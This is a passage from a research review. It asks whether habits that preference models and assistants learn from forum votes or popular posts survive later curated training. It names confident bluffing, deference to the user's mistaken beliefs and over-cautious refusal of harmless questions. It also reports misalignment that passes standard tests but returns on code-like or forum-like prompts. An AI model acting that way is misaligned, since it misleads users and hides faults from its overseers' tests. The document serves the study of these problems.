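Fine-tuning could also change the model more than one would expect from the number of pairs. The 800,000 curated pairs are about a nineteenth of the 15 million vote pairs, but the researchers adjusted the model's weights after every 512 pairs during fine-tuning, compared with about every 10,000 during vote pretraining. Two passes through the curated pairs therefore take about 3,100 adjustments, twice the 1,536 in all of vote pretraining. Two passes through HelpSteer2 take only about 110.

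Gains in other skills shrank more slowly. Across eight measures of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the larger model's average gain fell from 5.2 points with the smallest dataset to 3.3 and then 0.8 as the dataset grew. On one set of mathematics problems, its gain was still 3.7 points with 800,000 pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model's average gain fell only from 2.6 points with the smallest dataset to 1.6 with the largest.

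The smaller model's results on OffsetBias are the best evidence in the tables that something learned from votes can survive training on a lot of curated data. With 800,000 curated pairs, vote pretraining still added 7.0 points to the model's uncorrected score but only 2.3 to its corrected one. On a set of answers with planted factual errors, it added 9.7 and 0.4 points respectively. Most of what survived seems to concern length and formatting, with the vote-pretrained model less likely to prefer a wrong answer because it was long or tidy. That tendency is useful, but a small model that can keep it through so much curated training might also keep a harmful one.

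The three datasets differ in kind as well as in size. The largest, the RLHFlow pool, probably contains forum votes, since a published version of it includes Reddit pairs from SHP. The model "without" votes in the RLHFlow column may therefore have trained on tens of thousands of them, which would narrow the gap even if fine-tuning erased nothing.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took versions of the larger model trained on 5, 10 or 15 million vote pairs and fine-tuned each on the same curated data. Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million vote pairs, but accuracy on checkable answers kept improving after that. Because the curated data was the same, those improvements must come from the additional votes, so some effect of the votes lasts through at least 100,000 curated pairs.

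The effect also appeared in models trained with a preference model as the reward. The Qwen team tuned two large preference models on its own comparisons, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each as the reward for training a 32-billion-parameter model. On the team's internal tests, starting from WorldPM raised the trained model's score for code from 56.6 to 64.5 and for creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1. These tests follow a method in which an AI judge compares answers, so the gain in writing could reflect better stories or a style the judge likes.

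The researchers mention only one possible sign that an unwanted habit survived. After fine-tuning, the larger model's results on safety tests were mixed, with differences of less than two points in either direction. They suggest the mixed results might be related to the caution about harmless questions that WorldPM developed during vote pretraining, though differences that small could also be due to chance.

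### What curated pairs never test

A preference model can score perfectly on a benchmark and still carry a bias that would shape a policy. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a simple argument about linear models that explains how, and it can be adapted to preference pairs. Suppose a preference model scores an answer as

$$r = w_c\, c + w_t\, t$$

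where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and $t$ is 1 if it sounds confident and 0 if it is hedged. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each training pair changes the weights in proportion to

$$(1 - p)\,(x_{\text{good}} - x_{\text{bad}})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right winner, and $x$ is the list of an answer's features, here $(c, t)$. If the two answers in a pair sound equally confident, the difference in $t$ is zero and the pair leaves $w_t$ exactly where it was.

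Suppose training on votes sets both the correctness weight $w_c$ and the confident-tone weight $w_t$ to 1, and that the answers in every curated pair match in tone. Fine-tuning raises $w_c$ to 3 but leaves $w_t$ at 1. The model then ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, even when the correct answer is hedged and the wrong one is confident, because 3 is greater than 1. Its accuracy on a benchmark of right and wrong answers is 100%, the same as that of a model with no tone bias.

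The bias still affects how a policy chooses between a confident and a hedged version of the same correct answer, because the confident version scores one point higher. By the formula in the section on majority views, with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the confident version by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Curated pairs that do vary in tone can also stop helping early. The factor $1 - p$ shrinks as the model assigns the right winner a higher probability. When the better answer already scores four points higher, the adjustment is about one twenty-eighth of what it would be for a tie. Fine-tuning therefore does little to remove a leftover preference from a model that ranks the curated pairs correctly for other reasons.

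Real models are not linear, and fine-tuning one feature can disturb others. Salman and colleagues tested whether a learned association survives fine-tuning in image classifiers. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large training set, then fine-tuned the model on new tasks whose pictures contained no squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused mistakes. The effect was strongest when the researchers retrained only the last layer and weaker when they retrained the whole network.

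They then scattered yellow squares at random across all the categories of the new task, so that the squares no longer predicted the category. Retraining the whole network now removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer left some of it. The number of squares in the original data did not clearly affect how much of the bias carried over. If the same holds for votes, a mild preference on a forum could carry over as much as a strong one.

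Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They agree that image models inherit biases, but report that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with little loss of accuracy. The two papers are compatible. Both support adding examples that break the link, which the developer must first identify.

Benchmarks can also miss biases in preference models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined four preference models trained on Skywork, a widely used curated collection. The researchers wrote extra training pairs in which an answer with jargon, vagueness or another superficial feature was marked as worse than a plainer version. Before training on these pairs, the models' rate of choosing the biased versions differed from people's by an average of 20.5 percentage points. Afterwards, the difference was 10.0 points.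 Overall scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, stayed about the same, so the benchmark probably would not have revealed the bias.

Curated data can strengthen a bias that a preference model learned from votes or introduce a new one, so a bias found after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the votes still influence the model. In the study's sample of Skywork's training pairs where only one answer used lists, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

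*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that preference models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards once a policy trains on them. Combining several preference models helped more when they came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. These models were pretrained on ordinary language, not votes, but the result suggests that differences from before fine-tuning can persist and affect how models score unfamiliar answers. It also limits what can be concluded from the half-point gain that Askell and colleagues saw on summaries, because their two models were scoring familiar material.

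### Values that survive from the base model

The closest study of whether earlier training persists is about the language models that preference models start from. Christian and colleagues gave preference models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the scores for large numbers of one-word answers. They sorted the answers using a psychology dictionary that distinguishes *agency* (words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom") from *communion* (words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

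Among ten leading preference models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Google's Gemma did. On average, the ten top-scoring words of a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for a Llama-based model. The base language models already differed in the same way before they were trained to score answers.

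To test whether preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own preference models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 curated pairs, the difference was largest at the start and shrank early in training. It stopped shrinking about a third of the way through and never disappeared, even though the models trained on every pair twice.

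Larger datasets reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma further. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, it took roughly 100,000 to largely overcome it. But even the largest dataset did not close the gap between these two and a third preference model, built on Qwen2.5, which favored communion even more than Gemma's did, so 100,000 pairs is not always enough. A striking difference also remained between two publicly released preference models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values as well.

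These results make it harder to assume that a curated stage erases what a preference model learned earlier. The inherited values probably survived because the curated pairs rarely bear on whether freedom is greater than love, as in the linear example. However, the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The image experiments suggest that a bias may survive more easily when much of the network can't change. The test also covers only one-word answers and two kinds of value.

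The influence of votes might be easier or harder to erase than these inherited values. WorldPM's vote data comes to about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while language models usually train on trillions, so the votes had far less opportunity to shape the network. But vote pretraining directly adjusts the score, which the later stage inherits and the policy is trained to increase. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in trained policies too, the base model and its pretraining data have more lasting effects on values than the choice of feedback data or training method.

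### The missing experiment

A direct test would train two preference models from the same base model on the same curated dataset, but train one of them on votes first. The base model must be the same because Llama, Gemma and Qwen models start with different values. The test should also include a third version, first trained only to predict the text of the same forum threads, as one of Askell and colleagues' models was. If this version ended up with the same tendencies as the vote-pretrained one, the cause would be the forum's writing rather than its votes.

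The curated datasets should differ only in size, so each should be drawn at random from the same collection. That collection should contain no forum votes, so researchers could use RLHFlow only after removing its Reddit pairs. Each dataset size would need several training runs with different random seeds, because *Helping or Herding?* shows that equally accurate preference models can disagree about unfamiliar answers.

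To test for tone, the researchers could use the matched plain, hedged and emphatic answers described earlier. To test for agreement, they could score the same wrong reply twice, once after a neutral question and once after the user has stated the mistaken belief, and do the same with a correct reply. If stating the belief raises the wrong reply's score and lowers the correct reply's, the preference model is rewarding agreement and not just misjudging the facts. To test for slant, they could reuse the paired political statements from Fulay and colleagues, keeping questions of fact separate from questions of policy.

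Let $b$ be the size of a bias, such as the average lead of plain answers over hedged ones. The share that survives is then

$$s = \frac{b_{\text{votes, then curated}} - b_{\text{curated only}}}{b_{\text{votes only}} - b_{\text{curated only}}}$$

If plain answers lead by 1.5 points after votes alone, 0.5 after curated data alone and 0.7 after both, then $s$ is 0.2, and fine-tuning has removed four fifths of what the votes added. The 0.5-point lead in the curated-only model comes from the annotators. Preference models can use different scales, so the researchers would first divide each model's scores by their spread on a common set of answers. The formula is useful only when votes and curated data lead to clearly different biases, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

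Part of this experiment needs no new training, because Qwen has released WorldPM-72B along with versions fine-tuned on each of the three curated datasets. Ghazaryan and Dönmez have already measured stereotypes in the version trained only on votes. Running the same tests on the fine-tuned versions would show whether curated data changes the model's preferences. Qwen's release lists no matching models without vote pretraining, so researchers would have to train those. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs would take the least compute.

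The example in WorldPM's documentation shows why the test answers need to be carefully matched in style. A tidy list of sleep tips scores 0.63, while a reply that suggests going to bed earlier or taking "some pills" scores −1.64. That gap corresponds to a 91% predicted probability that the list is preferred. But the second reply is also shorter, unformatted and full of slang, and it ends with "idk". We can't tell from the scores whether the advice or the writing style lowered its score.

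## Whether an assistant keeps popularity-driven habits after cleaner training

An assistant can keep a habit after the reward that produced it is removed. Suppose a developer trains an assistant with a vote-based reward, notices that it bluffs, and then trains it further on carefully written answers. The bluffing could persist even if the new data contains nothing from any forum.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training a model on votes, retraining it on curated data and measuring which popularity-driven habits remain. The closest experiment trained models to imitate popular posts and then tried to repair the models. Other studies have tracked whether unrelated dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests, persist through later training.

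### Four models trained on popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) built two training sets from a million public Twitter posts. One set contained tweets of fewer than 30 tokens that had received more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control set contained tweets of more than 100 tokens that had received none. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens. The researchers trained copies of four chat models (Llama 3 8B and three smaller Qwen models) to predict the text of one set or a mixture of both. They then tuned every copy on 5,000 general instructions with answers so that it would behave like an assistant again.

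The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The reasoning column gives its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, when it reasons in writing first. The long-text column measures how well it finds and combines information in long passages. A higher risk score means the model complies more with harmful requests. Agreeableness comes from a personality test about what the model would do in everyday situations.

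| Share of short, popular tweets | Reasoning | Long texts | Risk | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 75.6 |
| 0% (control tweets only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 75.0 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 68.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 66.8 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 64.3 |

Reasoning got worse with every increase in the share of popular tweets, which is good evidence that the tweets caused the decline. But Llama was unusually sensitive, scoring 14.9 points lower after training on popular tweets than on control tweets, compared with gaps of 3.9 to 6.7 points for the three Qwen models.

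After training on the popular tweets, Llama mostly failed by skipping the reasoning. It got 501 science questions wrong, and an AI classifier found no reasoning before the answer in 75% of those cases. After training on short tweets regardless of popularity, it got 402 wrong, and the classifier found no reasoning in 30% of them. The model had apparently picked up the form of a popular post, which states a conclusion without explaining it.

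Agreeableness scores were lower after training on popular tweets than after training on control tweets in all four models, by 11 points in Llama and by 2 to 3 points in the others. This doesn't fit the simple idea that popular text teaches a model to go along with people. The popular tweets were also angrier and more negative, which may explain the difference. However, agreeableness on a personality test mostly measures warmth and cooperation, and a model could lose some of both and still flatter its user. The test also seems unstable, since Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control tweets alone.

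### How much of the damage came from popularity

The main experiment varied length and popularity together, so Xing and colleagues ran further tests on Llama 3 8B to separate their effects. The table shows how much each score changed between the control tweets and the tweets under test.

| Difference between the two sets | Reasoning | Long texts | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
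| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity hurt reasoning more than brevity did, while brevity did most of the harm to safety. Popularity and brevity were only weakly correlated among the tweets, so the effect of popularity wasn't just an effect of length. But popular tweets also differ from other tweets in author and topic, and Xing and colleagues point out that an influential account can make a poorly written post popular. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the features that readers liked.

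Two more controls make the damage from popularity look smaller. When the researchers trained Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text from a cleaned collection called C4, its reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 66.6. More than half of the 20-point fall after training on popular tweets might therefore have happened with almost any further training of this kind. Randomly chosen tweets lowered the long-text score from 93.9 to 76.4, about three quarters of the fall that popular tweets caused, so most of the damage to that skill seems to come from tweets in general.

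### Attempts to repair the models

Xing and colleagues first tried to repair Llama without training, by telling it which kinds of reasoning failure its answer contained and asking for a revision. When Llama diagnosed its own failures, it made even more errors. After six rounds with critiques from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, Llama skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model. GPT-4o-mini may also have supplied some of the facts and logic, so this doesn't prove that Llama's own ability was intact.

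The researchers then tried to repair the model with more training. One method tuned it on up to 50,000 instructions, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the popular tweets. Another trained it on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, followed by the usual instruction tuning, and a third did the same with the control tweets. Instruction tuning worked best, but the best repaired models still scored 17.3 points worse than the original on reasoning, 9 on long texts and 17.4 on risk. Based on the scores in the first table, the repairs recovered about 3 of the 20 points lost on reasoning, 14 of 23 on long texts and 10 of 27 on risk.

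Xing and colleagues conclude that the models had deeply internalized the damage. The repair data may be a simpler explanation for the remaining gap, at least in reasoning. The instructions came from Alpaca, a collection whose answers are mostly short, so they gave the model little practice in reasoning before it answers. Training on C4 had lowered the undamaged model's reasoning score by about 11 points, so it was unlikely to restore a damaged model's. Giving an undamaged model the same repair training would show how much of the gap comes from that training.

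The repairs were also small by a developer's standards. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tuned its models on an openly available mixture of 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens over two passes. That is several hundred times as much data as the largest repair in the tweet experiment used.

The models in that experiment also learned by imitation, with no reward for popularity. A model that learns to predict tweets picks up everything about them, including their brevity. A policy trained on a vote-based reward changes only in ways that raise its score, and on a forum such as Stack Exchange a careful explanation may well raise it. Xing and colleagues caution against extending their results to Reddit, where threads often contain longer arguments. Their study is therefore better evidence about training a model to imitate popular posts than about using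 votes as a reward.

### Dispositions that outlast later training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to drift back toward what they learned in pretraining. In their theory, a small disturbance changes a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If a model has seen 1,000 times as much text in pretraining as in fine-tuning, further training on something else would disturb what it learned in fine-tuning about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

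Researchers tested in two ways whether fine-tuned models tend to return to their earlier behavior. First, they saved three versions of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers was easier than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Second, they trained models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models first trained on the most positive or safe examples started with the highest scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended lowest. This effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The second test doesn't fully separate a return to pretraining from learning the new examples, since both would lower the score.

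If Ji and colleagues are right, how hard a habit is to remove depends on when the model learned it. A habit learned from a vote-based reward, late in training and from relatively little data, should be fairly easy to remove. One learned from popular posts in the pretraining text would be harder to remove, and the effect of any curated fine-tuning that suppressed it would be lost more easily than the habit itself.

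Tice and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that dispositions from pretraining can survive a realistic amount of later training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI systems. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations. They then gave every model the same fine-tuning and preference training, and tested each one on thousands of scenarios with a choice between a good and a bad action. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained on the extra documents did so 9% of the time.

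Adding documents about AIs behaving badly to pretraining raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning this model chose badly less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear picture of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. Some of the harm did persist when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining. Their safety data mostly concerned dangerous requests, not the kind of problem in the scenarios, so fine-tuning put little direct pressure on the dispositions they were measuring. They also trained only one model of each kind.

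A disposition can also survive without showing up in tests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and finished pretraining each on a different 500 million tokens of text. After identical fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Further training on preferences from UltraFeedback made all of them refuse less. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with discussions of harmful requests. When the later training rewarded only correct arithmetic, the drops were 16.9 and 6.1 points.

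By analogy, an assistant trained on votes could seem free of popularity-driven habits after curated fine-tuning and still respond differently to the next round of training. But the advantage shrank as the amount of final text decreased, from about 9 points when that text equaled 1% of the earlier training text to 3 points at 0.1% and half a point at about 0.01%. It also disappeared when ordinary web text followed the discussions of harmful requests.

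How a model learns a behavior may also affect how durable the behavior is. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a trained behavior survived later training better when the researchers had mixed in answers written by the model. Reinforcement learning always trains a model on its own answers, so habits learned from a vote-based reward might be more durable than Ji and colleagues' theory implies.

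### Whether later training removes a habit or hides it

Some of the most detailed work on repairing models concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user may start giving dangerous medical advice.

When a misaligned model recovers quickly after retraining, the improvement may partly reflect a change in style. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress emergent misalignment, even when they came from a different field than the bad ones. The paper doesn't extend this claim to bad behavior in general. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery, with about 40 examples of safe advice sharply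 reducing misbehavior in a model trained on risky financial advice. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

Other repairs leave the problem in place under some conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data. Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts, but 22.3% of the time when the researchers asked it to format its answer as Python code.

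If popularity-driven habits behave the same way, an assistant could answer ordinary questions in a measured way but go back to writing what would get upvotes when a user pastes in a Reddit thread. Tests of an assistant after cleaner training should therefore include prompts that look like forum posts.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested whether later training undoes edits to models' weights that made them either briefer or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, including some that the example answers refused, restored much of the tendency to refuse but on average left the models brief. It did not reverse the edit to the weights, so even where the behavior recovered, fine-tuning may only have masked the change. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, both changes survived, although the preference model gave harmful answers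 low scores. The researchers attribute this to a much sparser training signal, and warn that the two tests used different data and settings.

### What decides whether a habit lasts

The formula from the section on majority views shows why the direction of a later reward counts for so much. Suppose a vote-based reward scores the confident version of an answer 0.4 points above the hedged one. As in the earlier example of a 60–40 majority, a KL penalty weight of 0.1 turns an even split into 98% confident answers. The developer then switches to a cleaner reward and measures the KL penalty from this new starting point. If the cleaner reward's scores differ by $\Delta$, training multiplies the odds of the confident version by a further $e^{\Delta/0.1}$:

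| Lead of the confident version under the later reward ($\Delta$) | Confident answers after both stages |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 88% |
| 0 | 98% |
| +0.2 | 99.8% |

A reward that is neutral about tone leaves the habit unchanged, however long training continues. A reward that discourages the habit half as strongly as the original reward encouraged it removes surprisingly little of it. Real training is more complicated, but the example explains how a policy could keep its tone through a lot of clean training.

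An assistant trained to imitate example answers moves toward the mix of styles in those answers, so examples that hedge appropriately can reduce habitual overconfidence even if nobody has labelled confident answers as worse. The effect depends on both the amount of data and its coverage, since the habit may survive on kinds of prompts that the examples leave out.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied how training changes the stances models take on political questions. Fine-tuning on example conversations changed these stances quickly. One Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, most of it in the first tenth of training. Later preference training on UltraFeedback usually changed stances less, although support for action on climate change rose by up to 27 points with one method. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the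 changes were usually smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets express nearly the same values. When they built pairs that differed sharply in values, preference training reshaped the models' stances. By the same reasoning, curated pairs that match in tone can't correct a preference model's bias about tone.

Habits that later training also rewards should be the hardest to remove. In Williams and colleagues' study, simulated users kept rewarding harmful encouragement, and adding safety data barely reduced it. Paid annotators and AI judges are less extreme, but many preference models trained on their judgments score hedged answers lower, and some groups of raters prefer answers that agree with them. A confident tone and deference to the user are therefore the habits most likely to persist after a developer stops using votes. Forum slang and one-line jokes should fade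 sooner, because curated answers rarely contain them and later rewards are unlikely to favor them.
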